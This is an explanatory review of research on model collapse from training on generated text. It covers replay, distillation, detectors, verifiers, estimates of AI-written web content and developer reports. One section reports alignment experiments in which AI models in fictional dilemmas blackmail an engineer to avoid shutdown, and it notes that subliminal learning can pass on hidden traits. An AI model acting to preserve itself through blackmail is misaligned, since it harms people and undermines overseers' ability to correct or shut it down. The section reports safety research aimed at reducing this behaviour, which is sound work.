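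In one experiment, a 205-million-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and then on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Without replay, it got worse at predicting the educational text. With distillation, replaying self-generated text prevented this about as well as replaying the real training text. Ordinary next-word training on replayed text was only slightly less effective.

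The loss mattered more when they taught Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, to the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Llama's training text is not public, so they replayed either text that the model generated from only a start-of-text marker or the training text of another model, OLMo 3. Distillation on either text almost eliminated the drop in general-knowledge scores. But ordinary next-word training on the OLMo 3 text caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this training made the model learn a second new kind of text, whereas distillation only trained it to keep its predictions unchanged.

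Generated text can work so well here because the aim is to keep the model as it was, and the original model's own predictions are the right target for that. The same text can still be poor material for learning about the world. Replay of this kind will preserve the original model's mistakes along with its knowledge.

Self-generated replay also needs a model with spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained small models mostly on English and then taught them Spanish. A model first trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. One first trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had little capacity left, and could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other.

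Most of these experiments added only one new task, so they don't show what happens after many rounds of training on generated data. In a small test with four tasks in a row, including adding and sorting digits, a model replayed examples it had generated each time and forgot nothing. But these tasks have exact answers, and the generated examples looked just like the original training data. The flower generators had no exact rules to keep their copies accurate.

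Developers who still have the original data can combine it with generated replay. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes further training of Nemotron 3 Super, an open language model whose later-stage training data is public. The developers added some of that data to the training mix, along with new text generated by the unmodified model. All the generated text came directly from that model, so it had gone through only one round of generation.

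## Experiments: training when most of the data is generated

In experiments, as in theory, language models get worse when they train repeatedly on generated text, and keeping human text in the training data limits the damage. The experiments also show that the outcome depends heavily on each model's decoding method, the procedure for selecting words from its predictions.

### The first loop with a language model

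Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, published as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) after a 2023 preprint. They started with OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model that Meta had already trained on general text, and trained it further on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, and trained the next model on those continuations. They repeated this for nine generations, always taking the prompts from the original articles.

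They measured perplexity, the number of equally likely words that would leave a model just as uncertain about the next one. Lower is better. On WikiText-2, the extra training reduced the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations were trained without any original data, the reported loss of performance was "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Since the first model scored 34, this presumably means an increase of 20 to 28 points, to between 54 and 62. The later models would then be much worse than the first one, but still better than a model that had never trained on these articles.

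When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. Those models made ten passes over their data instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

Given a prompt about the builders of medieval churches, the first model continued with a muddled passage on church architecture, and the ninth with a list of jackrabbits that had tails of different colours. Over the generations, the models wrote more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, which fits the expected loss of the distribution's tail. They also began to write some text that the first model would almost never have produced, so new errors appeared as rare material disappeared. Discouraging repetition did not help, and perplexity roughly doubled.

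### How the models choose their words

Shumailov and colleagues generated text by beam search, which compares several possible continuations and keeps the most probable one. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025), Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos ran a similar loop with six ways of choosing words, using GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million). Each new model trained only on continuations the previous one had generated. The table gives perplexity on real Wikipedia text.

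| Way of choosing words | GPT-2 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any generated data | 29.3 | 13.4 |
| *After nine generations:* | | |
| Always the most probable word | 82.7 | 90.2 |
| Beam search | 78.1 | 88.9 |
| Random, with the model's own probabilities | 58.6 | 14.8 |
| Random, at a temperature of 0.9 | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| Random, from the 50 most probable words | 48.4 | 19.0 |
| Random, from the likeliest words that make up 95% | 49.0 | 21.8 |

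Beam search did far more damage than any of the random methods. Drayson and colleagues note that developers rarely use it for open-ended writing, so collapse would probably happen more slowly in practice than it did in the 2024 experiment.

SmolLM2 hardly deteriorated over nine generations when text was sampled from its unadjusted probabilities. The error from finite samples, which theory treats as unavoidable, was therefore small in that run, and most of the damage in SmolLM2's other runs came from sampling that favoured likely words. At a temperature of 0.9, which favours likely words only slightly, a score for varied wording still fell from 83 to 24, compared with 89 for human text.

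With GPT-2, by contrast, sampling words from the model's own probabilities gave the highest perplexity of the four random methods, and the text ended up varied but incoherent. A weaker model probably gives some probability to many words that don't fit, and a method that never excludes unlikely words will sometimes pick them.

### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who proved the bound for accumulation in linear regression, also tested it on language models. Loss rose when they replaced the data in each generation but not when they accumulated it. However, the models given accumulated data also trained for longer, because one pass over a growing dataset takes more steps.

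*Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) added a third scheme, in which the data accumulates but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. If every generation adds as much text as there was at the start, the tenth model trains on only about a tenth as much human text as the first. The paper tested all three schemes on fitting a bell curve, estimating a distribution by placing a small bump at every data point, and further training a language model.

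Each scheme had the same result in all three settings. Replacement led to collapse. Under full accumulation, test loss stayed bounded even as the human share of the data approached zero. With fixed-size samples, performance declined slowly rather than sharply. This third scheme best matches the situation of a developer whose computing budget can't keep up with the growth of the web.

Drayson and colleagues also limited the sample size, and found that adding text from earlier model generations to the latest model's text made almost no difference. They attribute the contrast with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' results to that limit. Old generated text is therefore a poor substitute for human text when the sample size is limited.

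### Skipping words the model already expects

Instead of changing the data, a developer can change the loss. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, noticed that a language model they had trained further was much more confident about text it had written itself than about text it had not seen. Their method, truncated cross-entropy, therefore ignores every word that the model already predicts confidently:

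loss = −log p if p ≤ γ, and 0 if p > γ

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, and γ is a threshold, usually 0.9. The model learns only from words for which p is below γ.

They explain the idea with a bell curve. Suppose that each generation over-represents typical values and so loses 8% of its variance. Leaving out all values within a tenth of a standard deviation of the centre when training the next generation removes about 8% of the examples. The remaining examples have about 8.6% more variance, which roughly cancels the loss. If too many central values are left out, the variance can grow without limit.

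The researchers tested the method on versions of LLaMA and Gemma with about one billion parameters. In each round, the latest model rewrote the whole existing dataset, and they added one new batch of human text. After five rounds, only a sixth of the data was human, and models had rewritten the oldest batch five times. The table gives average accuracy on tests of grammar, everyday reasoning and knowledge of the training text.

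| Model and loss | Before any generated data | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, ordinary loss | 65.9% | 59.4% |
| LLaMA, truncated loss | 67.8% | 61.1% |
| Gemma, ordinary loss | 67.6% | 60.6% |
| Gemma, truncated loss | 68.9% | 61.5% |

The truncated loss gave better results throughout, but it helped just as much before any generated data was added. Accuracy fell by six to seven points from the first column to the second with either loss. By this measure, the method improves the model somewhat but doesn't slow its decline. On a second dataset, which added everyday reasoning and school mathematics, the truncated loss left LLaMA 2.6 points ahead after five rounds.

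The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that models tolerated over 2.3 times more generated data before collapse, though its conclusion puts the improvement at 1.7 times. The 2.3 figure comes from a single test of whether LLaMA had retained the facts in the oldest batch. Each question offered a true and a false continuation, so guessing would score 50%, and the researchers defined failure as a score below 75%. The model failed between the first and second rewriting with the ordinary loss, and after about three rewritings with the truncated loss.

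High confidence is also a less reliable sign of generated text on the open web, where that text comes from many models. In this experiment, it came from the same line of models that then trained on it. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues leave text from many models to future work.

### Favouring text that looks human

Drayson and colleagues used a separate detector, which they trained on human text from ten subject areas and on the output of 27 language models. It correctly classified about 95% of new texts from the same sources, and 86% of texts in a test with new subject areas and machine text from GPT-4, whose output was not in the training data.

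The detector does not delete anything. It gives each text a probability q of being machine-written, and the chance of drawing that text for training is proportional to

(1 − q)^b

where b is at least 1 and corrects for the detector's tendency to label too much text as machine-written. At b = 1, a text with a q of 10% is nine times as likely to be drawn as one with a q of 90%. At b = 2, it is 81 times as likely. The same text can enter the training set up to ten times.

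Performance stayed stable over nine generations with the detector, while models trained on the whole collection got worse. Final perplexity was lower with the detector in all twelve comparisons, by 1.5% to 7.4% in eleven and by 26% in the other, in which GPT-2 sampled words from its own probabilities.

When half the collection was human-written, the method gave better results than a perfect detector that removed all generated text. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen generated text has value. But the comparison was uneven, because the weighted draw produced a training set 50% larger than the whole collection, while the perfect detector left only the human-written half.

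Every test used the same original human text, which made up at least a third of the collection. The method works by finding that text, so it would have less to find if the human share were 5%. The method also did not improve every measure. With SmolLM2 at a temperature of 0.9, the generated text resembled human writing less closely in two of the three mixtures.

### Checking generated examples

A detector estimates where a text came from, whereas a verifier assesses whether an example is good enough to keep. Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are right, and that a verifier passes 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it passes 76 right ones and 2 wrong ones, so more than 97% of the selected data is correct, and the next model should improve. But if the verifier always misses the same kinds of error, it will keep passing them in every later round.

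Yi and colleagues analyse this pattern in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2026), separating short-term improvement from where the loop settles in the long term. Qiao, Du and colleagues cite it in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) for the point that selected data comes to reflect the verifier's limited view. They study institutions such as hospitals and banks, which can't share their records and so must check generated data against the few real examples they hold.

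They prove that such a check can cause collapse even when the data accumulates. In their model, each round adds only the generated examples that lie closest to a target. After 99 rounds, one batch in 100 is real. If the target is the true centre and the selected examples all lie very near it, the variance of the whole collection is then about 1% of its original value. Accumulation without selection preserves much more of the variance, because each new batch is nearly as varied as the data before it. With 100 examples per batch, the expected long-run variance is about 98% of the original, according to a formula from Kazdan and colleagues.

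Qiao and colleagues tested this with image generators. In each round, the generator made four times as many images as needed, and a selection method chose a quarter of them to add to the collection. The real photographs trained the first generator and then served as reference sets, divided among ten parties, but never entered the collection. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance from real images (lower is better) after ten rounds when the reference sets were skewed towards certain classes.

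| How the images were selected | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 106 | 95 | 96 |
| Nearest to the centres of groups of generated images | 102 | 89 | 87 |
| Nearest to the centre of the reference images | 116 | 111 | 87 |
| Best match to the variation in the reference images | 115 | 131 | 92 |
| Best match to a shared average of all ten reference sets | 85 | 69 | 75 |
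| Scores from all ten parties combined | 71 | 65 | 69 |

On the first two datasets, selecting generated images using a skewed reference set was worse than selecting them at random. The method in the second row, which groups the images by similarity without a reference set, did slightly better than random selection. The skewed reference set did less harm on faces, probably because even a skewed set of faces shows what faces have in common. When the reference sets were representative, the usual selection methods reduced collapse.

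In the last two rows, the parties cooperate without sharing their photographs. They exchange artificial datasets that lie partway between their own data and a common starting point, and use these to judge which generated images bring the whole collection closer to everyone's data. The method in the last row also gives an image less credit if it suits a party whose data is already well covered, which protects the rarer kinds of image. Qiao and colleagues warn that if most parties share a bias, the group will enforce it.

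### How bias grows over the generations

In the simplest case, Qiao and colleagues used only aeroplane images as the reference set for CIFAR-10 and selected the generated images nearest to the centre of that set. The variety of classes in the training data then shrank rapidly, although the generator had started with all ten.

A filter's small preference can have a large effect because it is applied in every round. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the data, and a filter passes half of everyone else's examples but only a quarter of this group's. Each round halves the ratio of the group to the rest, from 1:4 to 1:8, 1:16 and 1:32, so after three rounds the group's share is 3%. Random sampling can also eliminate a small group, but it is as likely to raise the group's share as to lower it, whereas a biased filter lowers it every time.

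Earlier research on fairness raised the same concern. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) reports that training on synthetic data amplifies bias. Shumailov and colleagues also point out that the rare events a collapsing model loses often matter to marginalised groups.

### One generation of generated text

Developers who train a language model from scratch usually deal with one round of generated text at a time and can choose the data mixture. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) compared mixtures by training more than 1,000 models, with up to three billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens.

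Kang and colleagues used a model with seven billion parameters to generate text in two ways. It rephrased web pages, either in a clear encyclopedic style or as questions and answers, and it wrote textbook chapters from outlines based on web keywords. The team then trained models on data that was 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% generated, and measured their loss on many kinds of human text.

Training on rephrased text alone was no better than training on ordinary web text. But a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss with five to ten times less training when there was plenty of data. For models with one billion parameters, 67% rephrased text worked about as well as 33%, while larger models did slightly better with 33%.

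Training on generated textbook chapters alone gave a notably higher loss than training on web text. A mixture with 67% textbook chapters also did worse than web text alone, but one with 33% did better once training exceeded about 20 billion tokens. Kang and colleagues call their evidence on model collapse mixed because they saw no decline with rephrased text at the scales they consider foreseeable, while mixtures with textbook chapters showed the pattern that theory predicts.

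The difference makes sense because rephrased pages are based on human-written ones, so they keep much of the web's range of subjects. A textbook chapter starts from little more than a topic, and the generator has to supply the rest. The speed-up from rephrasing would probably be smaller for a developer who had already filtered the web pages. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web text, and they compare rephrasing in a clear style to an aggressive form of quality filtering.

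The source of the facts also matters in *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities. The researchers turned about 58,700 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers, then trained models only on this generated text. Each factual question and answer came from a real passage. Simply prompting one large model had produced a narrow range of questions, so the system that wrote the questions drew their type, difficulty, language and style at random. A fifth of the questions called for a correction, a refusal or a hedged answer, so that the models would not learn to answer everything confidently.

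A model with about 600 million parameters, trained on generated text, scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than two otherwise identical models trained with the same amount of computation on human text, one on Wikipedia and the other on educational documents. It led by 11 to 14 points on open-ended questions. The two models trained on human text had received extra training in answering questions, but both still scored no better than chance on a standard test of general knowledge. Compared with other small models, the ones trained on generated text did poorly where broad web knowledge was needed, which the researchers attribute to the limited set of articles.

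These results are compatible with the finding that pure generated text has no advantage. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts human writing, whereas *It's All Training* measured how well a model answers questions after training largely on questions and answers.

### What the three methods can supply

The interventions that helped in these loops used human text, a detector trained on labelled examples, a representative reference set or the model's own confidence. All of these except the model's confidence bring in information from outside the loop.

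Replay, the main continual-learning method, can supply human text directly. Shumailov and colleagues in effect used replay, though not by that name, when they mixed 10% of the original data into every generation's training data. Replay doesn't identify which texts are human, so it works best with a collection that predates the loop of training on generated text. It could also help keep a detector of generated text up to date, as it did for detectors of generated images.

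Distillation brings in outside information only if the teacher has some. In *It's All Training*, the systems that wrote the questions and answers had learned from the output of a much stronger language model, so the small models benefited indirectly from that model's training as well as from the Wikipedia articles. In self-distillation, the teacher has no such advantage.

Self-distillation reinforces predictions that the teacher already makes, while truncated cross-entropy excludes confident predictions from the loss. Applying self-distillation to a model's own generated text could therefore increase the confidence that truncated cross-entropy is meant to limit.

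Adversarial training doesn't add human text or check what is missing. Like truncated cross-entropy, it concentrates on cases that are difficult for the model, but it creates them by altering existing examples. Its most plausible use in a loop is indirect, through making the detector more robust. Drayson and colleagues cite a detector by Hu, Chen and Ho that used a related technique, adversarial learning, for this purpose. Drayson and colleagues compared their resampling method with ordinary training and a perfect detector, so their tests don't show how adversarial training or distillation would perform in the same loop.

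A steady supply of real data may not prevent collapse if another source is deteriorating. Wu and colleagues analyse models that learn from one another, including one that trains on output from a stable source and from a second model that learns only from itself. The second model's errors keep growing, and the first model collapses too. A developer who relies on a teacher or on replay therefore also needs to know where the rest of the training data comes from.

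## Observation: generated data in the training of deployed models

Much of the training text for language models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots taken about once a month. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) and the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many of the archive's pages, old and new, contain text that a model wrote or edited. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, looked only at newly published pages.

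### How much of the web's text is generated

| Study | Sample | Detector error | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, from 71 Common Crawl snapshots | Missed about 28% of generated English text and 64% in other languages; flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022 | 24% of all pages in August 2026, after correction for these errors |
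| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages, from 49 Common Crawl snapshots | Flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT | 10% of all pages in July 2026; 35% of dated pages published since ChatGPT |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages first archived by the Internet Archive from August 2022 to May 2025 | No errors on texts of over 50 words, in small tests | About 35% of new websites by mid-2025 |
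| Graphite | 55,400 English articles in Common Crawl | Three detectors flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of human articles and missed 0.1% to 2% of generated ones | About 50% of new articles in early 2026 |

The share is higher among new pages than in the whole archive because the archive still holds many pages older than ChatGPT. Only 10% to 15% of the pages in Pew's samples had a publication date, and those pages were not a random selection. All four studies used a detector from the company Pangram, so some of their errors probably overlap.

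The two studies of the whole archive disagree widely on English pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 33% of English-only pages contain generated text, while Bestvater and colleagues estimate 10%. Both ran the same open Pangram model on the same archive a month apart. Bestvater and colleagues did not correct for generated pages that the model missed, but even if it found only 72% of them, the corrected share would be about 13%. Pew also ran some pages through Pangram's commercial model and got similar totals.

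The teams set different thresholds and prepared the text differently. Visokay and colleagues extracted each page's main text and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters, while Bestvater and colleagues scored all the body text, including menus and notices that may hide signs that a model wrote the text. Until someone tests how much these differences matter, the true share for English could plausibly be from a tenth to a third.

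Graphite finds that the generated share of new articles has stayed near one half since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues find that the generated share of all pages rose by 8.1 percentage points a year over the same period, up from 4.6 in the two years before. A steady share of new articles would keep raising the overall share as new pages replace old ones, but it wouldn't make the overall share rise faster. Pages that aren't articles, such as those of small businesses, may explain the acceleration.

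### How false positives distort a low share

A detector's false alarms matter most when generated text is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pages are generated, and a detector flags 90% of generated pages and 2% of human ones. It flags 18 generated pages and about 20 human ones, so the apparent share of generated pages is 3.8%, nearly twice the true 2%. If 500 of the pages were generated, it would flag 450 of them and 10 human pages, and the apparent share would be 46%, slightly below the true 50%.

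Researchers can correct for both kinds of error:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the first case this gives (3.76% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 2%. But a researcher who thought the false-positive rate was 1% would get 3.1%, about 1.5 times the true value.

The false-positive rate is hard to know because it can be much higher on real web pages than in tests. Visokay and colleagues set the threshold of the open Pangram model to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark. On pages from before 2022, when models wrote very little of the web, the detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones, possibly because of site templates. They therefore estimated separate rates for different kinds of page. Their corrected estimate of the model-written share is still about 2% for December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT's release,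 so one or two percentage points of the final 24% may also be error.

Low estimates for particular kinds of site are the least certain. In Bestvater and colleagues' data, the detector flagged 0.41% of .gov pages in early 2021 and 0.76% in 2026. The 2026 figure is about five of 669 pages, and more than half of those could be false alarms. Visokay and colleagues estimate 5.8% for .gov pages.

### Images

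Nobody seems to have measured the share of generated images across the whole web, and Dolezal and colleagues call for such studies. Detecting these images would be a serious obstacle. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025), five detectors were 94% to 100% accurate on images from the generator they were trained on, but only 26% to 55% accurate on three kinds of face swap.

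General-purpose models also often misclassify images. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on 340 images, half of them generated. It missed about a third of the generated images and flagged about a tenth of the real ones. A survey with that many false alarms could not reliably measure the share of generated images if it were only a few per cent. People do little better than chance on difficult images. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 54% among 165 people.

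### Checking a collection of unknown origin

A developer has to decide which pages to keep, which is harder than estimating what share of them is generated. If a third of a set of English pages were generated and a developer discarded every page that the open Pangram model flagged, about one eighth of the remaining pages would still be generated, based on the error rates in the table. The same filter would discard more than a quarter of human-written bilingual pages.

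Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose scoring whole collections, so that errors on single documents average out. They measure how varied the vocabulary is, how sharply the frequencies of rare word sequences fall off, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is. The score is the distance between these measurements, f, and their averages in older human text, μ:

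s = √( (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) )

Σ describes how the measurements vary together in human text, so a deviation counts for more if it is rare in human text. The method requires only a sample of text from before text generators were common, so the suspect text doesn't need labels.

The September 2026 tests were very small. In one, the score ranked collections by their share of generated text with a correlation of 0.93, but vocabulary variety alone reached 0.97. The contamination was easy to detect from vocabulary because it consisted of repetitive templates that the researchers had written by hand. In another test, with text from four small language models, the score was higher for a generated document than for a human one 81% to 97% of the time, but the test used only 12 documents of each kind per model.

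False alarms were a problem here too. A threshold meant to flag 5% of clean text flagged 21% of clean encyclopaedic, legal and clinical text. Better calibration lowered the rate to 4–7% across six kinds of text, but most of that text came from templates instead of real documents.

Myakala and colleagues also tested whether removing suspect text helps a model learn. They put eight invented facts into a collection that was 70% contaminated and trained a small model on it. The model still learned seven or eight of the facts, so filtering had little to improve. When they removed the highest-scoring 75% of the collection, they deleted two or three of the documents that stated the facts, and the model learned fewer facts.

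The method may still be useful, but Myakala and colleagues have not yet compared it with existing detectors or tried it on text from repeated generations. It does not yet give developers a proven way to check a web-scale collection.

### What developers disclose

Developers also generate training data on purpose, in very large amounts. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters that was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The project generated more than 8 trillion tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. The report's abstract and introduction do not mention adversarial training, distillation or continual learning.

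*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models with up to 375 billion parameters. Four of them share a pre-training corpus of 22 trillion tokens, and the developers generated roughly 10 trillion tokens for pre-training. In later training of the largest model, copies of it carried out tasks that involved, for example, a search engine or a simulated user. A verifier scored each result, and training made successful behaviour more likely. This serves much the same purpose as keeping generated reasoning only when its answer passes a check, since success depends on something other than the model's own confidence.

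The *K2-Horizon* developers used distillation from several teachers to improve their smallest model, not to protect it from generated data. The report's table of contents lists no section on adversarial training or continual learning. Replay, a continual learning method, has been used elsewhere, for example in the further training of Jupiter-N.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares real and generated text as training data for the model Steerling-8B. The developers took one partly trained model and trained separate versions of it on 10 billion more tokens of real web text, generated questions and answers based on the same pages, or a mixture of the two. The average scores were 44.0%, 44.1% and 43.9%, respectively. The version trained on real text did slightly better on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the developers chose real text.

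### Generated documents and stories in the training of Claude

Anthropic has tested whether generated text can improve a model's behaviour in situations that the text does not describe. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the base models behind them.

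The researchers began with training text that closely resembled the test. Claude generated similar dilemmas, and they kept about 10,000 responses in which the AI behaved well. Training on these lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses under instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. With the best instructions, the rate fell to about 3%, or about 1% with more data.

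A different kind of text achieved the same result with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. In these conversations a user faces the dilemma and asks the AI for advice. The researchers made them as follows:

1. They divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, into sections.
2. They generated situations in which a user wants help with a difficult problem.
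3. Claude wrote the user's request, then reviewed and improved it.
4. Claude wrote a response under instructions to follow the constitution.
5. Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the response to fit it better.

The last step mattered most. Without it, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader automated assessment than models trained on the dilemmas themselves.

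Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote the text and learned from it, so this was in effect self-distillation from a teacher with extra information. In mathematics, such a teacher sometimes made the student worse on unfamiliar problems. The result may have been better here because the extra information consisted of principles and reasons, which a model can apply to new cases. Subliminal learning can pass on hidden traits when teacher and student share a base model, as they did here, so checking the text alone may not be enough.

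Kutasov and colleagues also generated documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving well. Training on a large set of both reduced blackmail in the test from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment on a Haiku-class model, the benefit of the documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

These results show that training on generated text can have useful effects well outside the situations the text describes. They involve one company's models and a limited set of tests, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why the methods work. The experiments also covered only one round of generation, with the constitution as a fixed reference, so they don't show what would happen if each new model were trained mainly on the previous model's stories.

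### What continued progress shows

Language models have kept improving while generated text has spread through the web and into their training data. In its developers' tests, the largest *K2-Horizon* model ranked first or second among five recent open-weight models on most agentic and coding benchmarks. This continued improvement is strong evidence against forecasts that generated data would soon ruin new models in general.

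The good performance of deployed models trained partly on generated data isn't evidence that the training algorithm protected them, because developers also filtered their data, kept human text, checked answers and used more computing power. Human text also remains plentiful. Of the 71 web snapshots that Visokay and colleagues sampled, 30 date from before 2022, and an average snapshot has about 1.6 billion pages with enough text to analyse. A developer who combines old and new snapshots is accumulating data rather than replacing it, which is much safer in both theory and experiment.

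Researchers also can't measure the harm from contaminated data by checking whether models are improving. If a better architecture and more computing power add 10 points to a test score and contaminated data takes away 3, the score still rises by 7. To measure the 3-point loss, researchers would have to compare the model with one trained the same way on cleaner data.

Several such comparisons could separate the possible causes:

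| What researchers vary | What they keep the same | What a difference would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from 2021 or from 2026 | Amount of text, filters, model and training | Harm from newer web text |
| Filters and answer checks, on or off | Source of the data, final amount of text, model and training | Protection from selecting data |
| Share of older human text | Total amount of text, model and training | Protection from human text, including replay |
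| Ordinary training, adversarial training or distillation | Data, model size and computing power | Protection from the training algorithm |
| Computing power | Data and training algorithm | Whether scale reduces the harm or adds to it |

The first comparison should use questions answerable in 2021, since newer pages also contain newer facts. In a small test of the data alone, Steerling-8B's developers found almost no difference after one short round. *K2-Horizon* makes larger tests easier by releasing its pre-training data, code and 380 checkpoints. Measuring the effect of generated data would still require training a matching model without it.

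### Losses that headline scores would miss

Headline benchmarks can miss the loss of rare knowledge because rare cases barely affect an average score. The *K2-Horizon* developers chose their data mixture by its predicted benchmark scores, so a loss that those benchmarks don't measure could not have affected their choice.

Generated text is most common on sites that are likely to hold rare information. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 27.5% of pages on the web's least-connected sites contain it, compared with 11.6% on the best-connected ones. The least-connected sites include those of small businesses and local organisations. Some may be the only source for a local or specialised fact, so a filter that wrongly discards a page could remove that fact from the training data.

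*It's All Training* gives an example of narrower knowledge in a model trained only on generated text. When asked about people and things outside its source articles, the model declined to answer in 67% of cases, compared with 7% for a model trained on web text. The model still lacks that knowledge, though declining is better than inventing an answer.

The evidence on variety is mixed. Dolezal and colleagues found that generated pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human pages were. They found no significant link between the amount of generated text and similarity of style, but they measured style by comparing three-character sequences, which could miss increased use of certain phrases. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes had become about twice as frequent on web pages since 2023, and phrases of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly three times as frequent.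 These figures describe the web, and don't show how much variety the output of models trained on it has lost.

Developers have seen models lose variety for other reasons. When the *K2-Horizon* team trained their smallest model with reinforcement learning on mathematics, its word choices became too uniform, so they had to alternate mathematics with coding. Long training on extended tasks also made their small models prone to repeating themselves, and the team needed another round of training to correct this.

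Researchers could look for slow losses in deployed models by testing successive models on facts grouped by how often they appeared in text from before 2022. They could also prompt each model for the same story or proof many times and count how many results differ in substance. A decline limited to the rarest facts, or fewer distinct answers at the same average accuracy, would be a sign of gradual collapse, but researchers would need the comparisons above to tell whether generated data had caused it.
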